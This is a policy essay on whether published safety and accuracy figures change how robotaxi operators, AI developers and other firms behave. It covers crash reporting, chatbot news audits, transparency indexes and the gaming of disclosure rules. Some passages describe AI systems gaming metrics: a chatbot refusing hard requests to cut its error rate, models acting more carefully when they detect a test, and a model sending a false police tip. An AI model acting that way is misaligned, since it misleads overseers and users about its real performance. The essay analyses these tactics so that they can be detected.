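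Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of the crash. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to withhold every narrative, arguing that publication would cause it financial harm. As late as March, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep data about eight reported incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

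In May 2026, Tesla released the robotaxi crash narratives it had been withholding. Electrek found that inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes by rear-ending or sideswiping the robotaxis. Customers who took Tesla's silence as a sign of bad driving, as the theory of unraveling predicts, would have been largely wrong. But the narratives also showed that remote operators were driving the vehicles in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

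In a June letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla regularly redacts details of crashes involving Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance system, though their source dated from November 2025. They also objected to Tesla's own safety statistics. Tesla counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of it, rather than 30. Tesla also compared its crashes in which airbags deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes many milder ones.

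### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate, which they can do for hardly any other company. Teoh and colleagues divided Waymo's driverless crashes by those miles, then calculated a rate for human drivers from police records and official traffic estimates. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless vehicles did not use at the time.

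To make Waymo's crashes comparable with those of human drivers, researchers judged from each crash narrative whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the comparison down by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven very few miles there.

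Waymo's own figures are newer and cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The injury figure looks almost identical to the 81% that Teoh and colleagues found, but the underlying rates are far apart:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo vehicles | Human drivers | Difference |
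|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, all cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | −76% |
| Waymo, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |

The two human crash rates for San Francisco differ by a factor of five. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its vehicles drive most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. It also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Teoh and colleagues made no such correction and used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Each choice is defensible. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

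A more awkward problem is that many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so nobody inside can be hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty vehicle. Jang looked at driverless crashes from several companies that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Somebody was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it doesn't come from better driving, and it could disappear if empty robotaxis add to traffic.

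The companies also write the crash narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle hit the other vehicle. Jang had a language model classify the same crashes from the narratives, and its classification matched in only seven, even though it was instructed to use the contact alone. Teoh and colleagues relied on human readers, but they read the same kind of text.

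Some evidence doesn't depend on these narratives. Jang used recorded contact points to show that, in rear-end crashes of reasonable severity, automated vehicles were hit about eight times for every time they hit somebody else. Abrupt braking by the automated vehicles could explain part of that imbalance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. Compared with newer human-driven cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo took part in that research, but the claims came from other people.

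Together these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles crash less than the average human driver in the cities where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the vehicles may still do worse than a careful driver. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, so it is unsurprising that Waymo had none. None of these findings apply to companies that don't publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to publish mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles counted separately.

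### Whether the vehicles drive differently

No study described here isolates the effect that reporting has on how the vehicles drive. The federal order took effect for all the named companies at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and no equivalent national record exists from before 2021.

Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, with declines in both Phoenix and San Francisco. This doesn't show that mandated reporting made Waymo safer, because companies had to report in both years, the numbers of crashes are small, and Waymo could hardly have expanded without improving its software. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided the number of self-driving incidents in a public database by California test miles over four years and found no statistically significant trend in the rate.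 That is weak evidence either way, because many of the incidents happened outside California.

The clearer changes followed single events and a regulator's intervention. According to the Assembly briefing, the DMV has acted against only two self-driving companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, and neither case began with a poor disengagement ratio. Pony.ai lost its permit after one of its test vehicles hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021. The company corrected the faulty code immediately after the crash, before NHTSA had finished investigating. Cruise halved its fleet in August 2023, at the DMV's urging, after its vehicles blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire truck. Complaints led NHTSA to investigate Cruise's vehicles for braking too hard, and the agency closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

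Crash reports help regulators decide where to look. In a letter asking Tesla for information on whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws, NHTSA cited 62 complaints, 14 reports under the federal order and four media reports that might be relevant. The crash reports were useful, but NHTSA would probably have investigated without them.

California's required count of immobilized vehicles may be a better test of whether disclosure changes conduct, because Waymo also operates in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, where the state rule doesn't apply. Comparing the cities would miss the effect if Waymo improved its software everywhere at once. But if Waymo responded by sending staff to stuck vehicles faster in San Francisco than in Phoenix, dispatchers' call records from the two cities would show the difference.

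## Outside tests that name AI companies

The most direct evidence on whether published figures change what AI companies do comes from outside tests that no law required. Researchers and journalists give several companies' products the same photographs or questions, score the results and publish them under the companies' names. These results are easier to compare than companies' own usage figures, which come from different mixes of cases.

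### Face analysis and the Gender Shades audit

The best-known case is now dated, because it concerned products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of them, from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the faces in two standard collections of test photographs were 80% and 86% light-skinned, so a product could score well on them while doing badly on darker faces. For their own test they used photographs of members of parliament, with a much more even mix of men and women and of skin types.

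All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in this table is the difference in error rate between the groups on which a product did worst and best:

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
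|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

The named companies improved a great deal in 15 months, mostly on the group they had served worst. Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison group for judging whether naming caused the improvement. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also didn't pick them at random. They added Amazon, for example, after learning that it was promoting its product to police.

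The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, so the audit evidently influenced them. It is less clear that publicity was necessary, because the researchers had sent all three companies the results privately in December 2017, and IBM had a new version to show when the study came out two months later. IBM may have been responding to the findings themselves, or to knowing that the *New York Times* would soon have them.

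The improvement was probably at least partly real. The companies couldn't train on the test photographs directly because the researchers hadn't shared them, although the published paper explained how to assemble a similar set. But the scoring ignored photographs in which a product failed to find a face, so a company could have lowered its product's error rate by having it skip difficult photographs, much as a surgeon can lower their patients' death rate by turning away the sickest.

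IBM also ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%. Both numbers may be correct, but a customer who needs an answer for every photograph would see an error rate closer to 17.0%.

The fix created a consent problem that the audit didn't measure. IBM built a collection of more varied faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

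Later government testing suggests that the improvement was narrow. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. These results show that a fix for guessing gender had not solved the wider problem, but they cover most of the industry, so the three named companies may still have improved at matching.

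In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face-recognition products to police, at least temporarily. Campaigners and politicians had cited Gender Shades for two years, but the nationwide protests over racism and policing at the time were probably the more immediate cause.

### How chatbots answer questions about the news

In December 2024 the BBC asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news, and BBC journalists who knew the topics rated the answers, according to Press Gazette. The BBC published the results in February 2025. It then repeated the test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages.

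The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the second round. The broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free version of each assistant in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing and context, for opinion presented as fact, and for opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster, and rated each problem as minor or significant.

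| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini came last mainly because it often gave no source or linked to a page that didn't support the claim. On accuracy alone, the four were almost tied, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers. The overall ranking is therefore of little use to a reader who cares only whether the answers are right.

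The BBC's own answers allow a rough comparison over time:

| Significant problem | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

With samples of this size, the overall drop is unlikely to be chance, but the drop in inaccurate answers could be. Gemini's inaccurate answers fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve on accuracy. Gemini, the worst performer, improved most, as one would expect if bad publicity had prompted changes. But some of its improvement may be chance, as with badly rated hospitals, and Google may have changed the model behind Gemini for unrelated reasons.

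The two rounds also differed in ways that bias the comparison in opposite directions. The BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the true improvement was larger than the measured one. But the broadcasters had to agree on the second round's questions further in advance, so those questions probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That would make the measured improvement too large.

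The first results also had little time to have an effect, because the second round began less than four months after the BBC published them. The BBC tested the same four assistants both times, with no unnamed assistant for comparison.

The companies' public replies reveal little. The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* cites statements that Google, OpenAI and Microsoft made before the study appeared, so they weren't responding to its figures. The broadcasters have their own interests, since they compete with the assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their work. They also want developers to publish results regularly by language and market, which would be close to a public statistic on errors.

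Outside testing is labor-intensive. Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it called for enforceable accountability for AI companies, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the test results from October 2025.

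### NewsGuard's false claims, and the tests of 2026

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots more often. It asks them about false claims circulating online and records whether they repeat the claim, refute it or decline to answer. For the first year it published only combined results, but in August 2025 it began reporting each chatbot's results by name.

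The chatbots' combined rate of repeating false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. The EBU notes that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period, because they had started searching the web.

About half of the rise in false answers, from 18% to 35% of all questions, came from the chatbots answering more questions. In 2024 they answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood on 18%, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every question at that rate, false answers would have risen to 26%. The rest of the rise came from worse answers, or from the questions they used to decline being harder. A regulator that published only the error rate would have missed this, which is a good reason to publish the refusal rate too.

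The rise happened before NewsGuard named any companies, so it is not evidence about the effect of naming them. It fits the view that combined figures put little pressure on any one company, but the switch to web search is enough to explain the rise.

By August 2026, a test had found chatbots more likely than search engines to challenge false claims from propaganda. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The result is encouraging, but it can't be combined with the earlier figures to show a trend because the questions and the group of chatbots were different.

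Other tests that month were less favorable. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims, and some repeated the falsehoods even after Full Fact had published corrections. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of Full Fact reports on chatbots. If Full Fact keeps the same method, the series could be more useful for measuring change than separate investigations.

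A company that works only on its score for false claims could leave other faults uncorrected. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots can state facts correctly but fail on context and judgment, and so lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

### Scoring companies on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to rank AI developers. Its researchers, mostly at American universities, score each developer on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses the size of its training data or has a whistleblower policy. The index measures openness, not how well a model behaves, so at best it can show whether scoring makes companies publish more.

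Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The companies changed each year, but six appeared in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
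| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of the six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

(The 2025 edition gives two totals for Anthropic and Meta. The table uses the ones that match the changes it reports.)

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a new procedure. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to fill in a report. Companies used it to publish previously undisclosed information on an average of about 17 indicators each. So the index did make companies more open, at least in the reports they filled in for it. Some of the new information was modest, such as a statement that the company used no human labor to create training data.

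The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. For example, a developer used to get a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The researchers also added companies that disclose little, including xAI, which scored 14. The six companies in the table averaged higher in 2025 than in 2023, despite the harder test.

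Cooperation also fell. Fourteen companies submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 that the researchers approached did so in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public sources, and those scored about half as much on average. Part of that gap is due to who prepared the report. Mistral, for example, submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell from 55 to 18. The ten companies that took no part, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score, which probably embarrassed them less than coming last would have.

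Some companies did become more secretive, however. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Stricter indicators can't explain these cases, because the companies themselves published less.

IBM's score instead rose from 64 to 95, even though the test was harder. IBM and the next two companies in the ranking sell mainly to businesses, which may ask for this information before they buy. The largest developers mostly ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking can have only a limited effect unless customers or regulators use it.

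The score also depends on effort and presentation. After companies saw their provisional 2025 scores and responded, the average rose by almost ten points. IBM's answers closely followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied. A developer that lacks a figure, such as its energy use, can still get a point by saying so and naming the supplier that has it.

The next edition may make it possible to compare the effects of scoring with those of a legal duty. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers matched some indicators to the EU's template. If disclosure about training data improves but disclosure about computing power doesn't, the law is a more likely cause than the ranking.

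### Ordinary progress and artificial questions

AI companies release new models every few months to win customers, and a better model will usually make fewer mistakes on any list of questions, so results can improve for reasons unrelated to outside tests. Press releases from American workplace inspectors offered better evidence on the effect of naming companies, because inspectors issued them only for fines above a cut-off. There are too few large AI companies for a similar study, but the EBU could compare languages instead. It could publish each assistant's results in a randomly chosen half of the languages it tests and keep the others private until the next round. If results improved more in the published languages, publication would be the likely reason. The trial would miss any improvement that companies made in all languages at once.

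The tests also differ from normal use. The broadcasters told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their websites stopped doing so for the test. An ordinary user asking the same question may get an answer based on worse sources. NewsGuard's questions all concern false claims, so its 35% is not the share of all chatbot answers about the news that were false.

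## How published figures are gamed and how they can be checked

A company can improve a published figure in at least five ways without improving its conduct. It can decline to publish, fail to record bad events, make complaints hard to file, aim for a threshold, or choose easier cases. All five have happened under older disclosure rules, and AI companies could use versions of each.

### Hiring audits that few employers post

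New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the audit on its website, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

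Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for documents from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) had found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500 by November 2024. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all of it.

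Outsiders can't tell how many of the employers that published nothing broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it override other conclusions. So if two employers use the same software, only one may have to publish. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the survey said it didn't. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that an employer isn't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role in its decisions.

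The published audits also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews for a related study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't post it. This may be sensible for the client, because the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a low ratio on a public website could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case worth much more.

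The city also gave employers little reason to fear a fine. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency that enforces the law had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. When they made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

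At least one employer changed how it hires because of the law. It told Wright and colleagues that it uses hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. This may not have helped applicants, since no law requires the employer to publish how fairly its managers choose among them.

### Falls that nursing homes leave out

The US government publishes nursing homes' rates of serious falls on its Care Compare website, but the homes' own staff record the falls. The health department's inspector general compared these records with hospital bills (HHS OIG, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). The inspectors identified 42,236 falls in one year that had put a resident in the hospital with a major injury, such as a broken bone. The homes had not reported 18,369 of them.

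Homes with the best published rates, 2% or less, had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls the inspectors found. Homes with rates of 5% or more had failed to report about a third. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since leaving out falls lowers a home's rate whatever the reason. But it also means a family looking for a safe home may choose one that keeps poor records. One large home in New York reported only three of 13 such falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating of five stars.

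The inspectors did not try to establish why homes left out falls, but some of the evidence suggests carelessness. Homes omitted 54% of falls among residents who had stayed 100 days or less, compared with 27% among longer-term residents. The star ratings include the fall rate for long-term residents, so homes hiding falls to protect their stars would be expected to omit a larger share of falls in that group.

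### A complaint form in the Help Center

From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to report every six months on complaints about illegal posts. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2019) gives the first totals as 265,000 complaints for Twitter, 215,000 for YouTube and 886 for Facebook. Twitter and YouTube let users file a complaint under the law directly from a post. Facebook put the legal form in its Help Center. The button next to a post led to complaints under Facebook's own rules, which Facebook left out of its report.

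DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reports that the rivals' totals cover the full year. Even if that is right and the complaints were split evenly between the two halves of the year, YouTube had over 120 times as many as Facebook.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million. The office found that the form was "too hidden" and that the report should have included complaints made through both channels. Facebook planned to appeal. It said it was confident that its reports complied with the law, but that the law lacked clarity.

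Hiding the complaint form could even exempt a network from reporting, because the duty applied only to networks that received more than 100 complaints a year. Instagram received fewer and didn't have to publish a report.

### Arriving 14 minutes late

Since 1987 the US Department of Transportation has ranked airlines by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. A flight that is 16 minutes late counts the same as one that is three hours late. In 1995 Continental Airlines began paying every full-time employee $65 for each month the airline ranked among the top five.

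Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, predicted each flight's delay at the moment it landed, then measured how long the plane took to reach the gate. Continental's flights with a predicted delay of 15 to 16 minutes spent 13% less time taxiing (about 47 seconds) than its flights with a predicted delay under 10 minutes. The flights with the longer predicted delay were also about 50% more likely to arrive exactly one minute earlier than predicted. TWA's flights showed much the same pattern after the airline introduced a bonus like Continental's in 1996, but not before.

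Some employees may have written down an earlier time, since the effect was larger on aircraft that seemed to have their arrivals recorded by hand. But it also appeared on aircraft that recorded arrivals automatically, so some flights did reach the gate sooner. Few passengers would notice a minute's difference, but in simulations these small changes could move an airline up at least one place in the ranking.

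The ranking alone doesn't seem to have caused this behavior. Airlines that offered no bonus didn't single out flights near the threshold, and neither did three airlines that later offered bonuses only for ranking first or second, which they almost never did. A regulator that publishes AI companies' figures might therefore ask whether any employee's pay depends on those figures.

Airlines can also change what counts as late, because they write the timetable. Forbes, Lederman and Wither (2019), in *Quality disclosure when firms set their own quality targets*, point out that an airline can improve its reported punctuality by lengthening its scheduled flight times. For example, a flight that takes two hours will seldom be late if it is scheduled to take two and a half.

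The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) warns that even without the threshold, a ranking based on a wider range of delays might discourage airlines from serving delay-prone airports such as Newark and O'Hare. Airlines that avoided those airports would be choosing easier cases, like the heart surgeons who avoided high-risk patients.

### Refusing the hardest 5% of requests

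An AI company can lower its published error rate by having its system refuse hard requests. Suppose a chatbot helps people fix their home internet connections and receives 100,000 requests in a quarter. It gives wrong answers to 2% of the 95,000 ordinary requests and 30% of the 5,000 hardest. That makes 3,400 wrong answers, an error rate of 3.4%. If the chatbot refuses the 5,000 hardest requests, it gives 1,900 wrong answers to the remaining 95,000, and its error rate falls to 2.0%.

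Because of the refusals, customers avoid 1,500 wrong answers but also miss 3,500 right ones. If a right answer saves an hour and a wrong one wastes ten minutes, the refusals save customers 250 hours but lose them 3,500. Refusing could be better on balance for questions about drug doses, where one wrong answer may do more harm than several right ones do good. So a regulator can't treat every increase in refusals as gaming.

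The same company could also lower its error rate in other ways:

| What the company does | Published error rate | Wrong answers that customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything and counts every error | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Refuses the hardest 5% | 2.0% | 1,900, but 3,500 fewer right answers |
| Sends the hardest 5% to clerks who do no better, and counts those cases elsewhere | 2.0% | 3,400 |
| Redefines half of its errors as too minor to count | 1.7% | 3,400 |
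| Loosens its detector so that it finds only 60% of errors | 2.0% | 3,400 |
| Adds 100,000 trivial conversations, such as greetings, to the total | 1.7% | 3,400 |

Several of these resemble the older cases. A company that moves its failures to a human queue is acting much like a New York employer that puts a manager in charge to stay outside the hiring law. A detector that finds 60% of errors undercounts them, as nursing-home staff undercount falls when they record 57% of them. A company that relies on customers to report errors could hide the reporting form, as Facebook did.

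Incidents are especially easy to redefine because there are so few of them. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files and the customer restores them from a backup, a company could count the deletion as an incident or as a recovered error. A company with four incidents in a quarter could halve its total by reclassifying two.

### Measures that move in opposite directions

A regulator can make some of these tactics pointless by publishing pairs of measures in which gaming one makes the other worse. If the internet company must publish its refusal rate next to its error rate, readers will see refusals rise from zero to 5% as errors fall. The regulator could also combine the two by publishing right answers as a share of all requests. In the example, that share falls from 96.6% to 93.1% when the chatbot starts refusing. A company could also publish the clerks' error rate next to the chatbot's,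 and an airline could publish its scheduled flight times next to its punctuality.

Pairing error rates with refusal rates doesn't help against every tactic. A detector that flags fewer errors lowers the reported error rate and leaves the refusal rate unchanged. Padding the total with greetings lowers both rates, because 5,000 refusals are 5% of 100,000 conversations but 2.5% of 200,000. To prevent this, the regulator would have to define what counts as a request or require separate figures for each type of conversation. A chatbot could also answer the hardest questions so vaguely that graders would count the answers as neither errors nor refusals.

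### Outside records and unannounced tests

The inspector general's staff could count the unreported falls because hospitals bill the government separately. Researchers similarly found mismatches in European platforms' figures by comparing two sets of data, but the platforms had supplied both.

AI regulators could check published figures against refunds, complaints to consumer agencies and crisis lines' call records. If an airline's booking assistant misquotes baggage fees, for example, the airline will probably have to refund some passengers. But outside records cover only some failures. The check on nursing homes missed falls that didn't lead to a hospital stay, and a chatbot's bad advice about a marriage may leave no record outside the conversation.

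The agency that runs Care Compare intends to start using hospital bills to calculate nursing homes' fall rates. Its expert panel split evenly between two methods. One would add only falls that a home recorded as causing little or no injury but that the bills show caused a major one. The other would also add falls that appear only in the bills, which would catch homes that didn't record a fall at all. HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations to the agency as not implemented.

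Regulators can also test a system without warning. The comptroller's staff did this when they called New York's hotline, and an AI regulator could do it by sending a chatbot requests from ordinary accounts. The regulator could check whether the answers are right and whether the company counts complaints about wrong ones. The requests would have to be realistic, since models may behave more carefully when a request looks like a test.

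### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Regulators who can't check everything themselves often rely on private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the results were unreliable.

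A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, but the auditors' fees averaged about 24,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, while independent engineers found that 59% did.

The researchers and the regulator tested a new system on 473 factories, assigning about half of them to it at random:

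| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Factory chose | Random assignment |
| Payment | Factory paid a negotiated price | Central pool paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | None | Engineers repeated 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by 28%, according to Duflo and colleagues, and the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

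The experiment is unusually good evidence that more accurate figures can change the conduct they describe. But the audit reports went to a regulator with the power to close factories. It had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of them in the year before the experiment, so the factories were probably reacting to that threat rather than to public pressure. The researchers also changed four things at once and can't say how much each contributed, so a legislature that copied only the cheapest change might see a much smaller effect.

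Under New York's hiring law, employers hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did. An AI regulator could instead assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on AI companies, and have other graders recheck a fifth of the conversations the auditors sample. If an auditor falsified ten results, there would then be an 89% chance that the graders would recheck at least one of them. Random assignment would achieve less if only a few firms could do the work and all of them also wanted consulting contracts from the AI companies.

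### Penalties for false figures

Checks achieve little if a company loses nothing when a regulator catches it publishing false figures. Suppose a false figure is worth $5 million to a company and the regulator detects one in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable. Facebook's €2 million fine was small by this standard, although German law allowed up to €50 million. Losing permission to operate can be a much bigger threat, as it was for Cruise.

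If every mistake brought a very large fine, companies could avoid fines by measuring as little as possible. It would be better to reserve the largest penalties for figures that a company knew were false, and to let it correct honest mistakes without a fine.

### Lawsuits and aviation's confidential reports

Accurate reports can create legal risk too. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid account of an AI incident may explain what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. That information could help other developers avoid the same failure, but it could also help a plaintiff prove negligence.

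In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, who criticized the delay. If Anthropic had never looked for such incidents, it might have avoided the criticism. It is hard to know how often companies avoid looking to escape criticism, because those that do leave little evidence.

American aviation reduces this problem by keeping some reports confidential. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

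A separate federal board publicly investigates aviation accidents. American law bars plaintiffs from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although they can still use the underlying facts. Investigators can therefore publish what went wrong without deciding who has to pay.

An AI company may lack the reasons pilots have to report incidents. Pilots are on board when something goes wrong, and a copilot or controller may report the same event. An AI company may be the only one that knows what its model did. In health care, voluntary reporting led to missing incidents and data that researchers couldn't compare, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

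### Confidential reports with public totals

A legislature could combine the two approaches. Companies would send a regulator a full, confidential account of each event and publish only totals. Engineers could then explain a failure without supplying evidence for a lawsuit, and customers could still compare companies by their totals. California's SB 53 partly does this, with confidential incident reports and yearly totals, but the totals won't name companies.

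Two proposals would strengthen confidential reporting. CSET recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, and creating an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and testing safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. The brief notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

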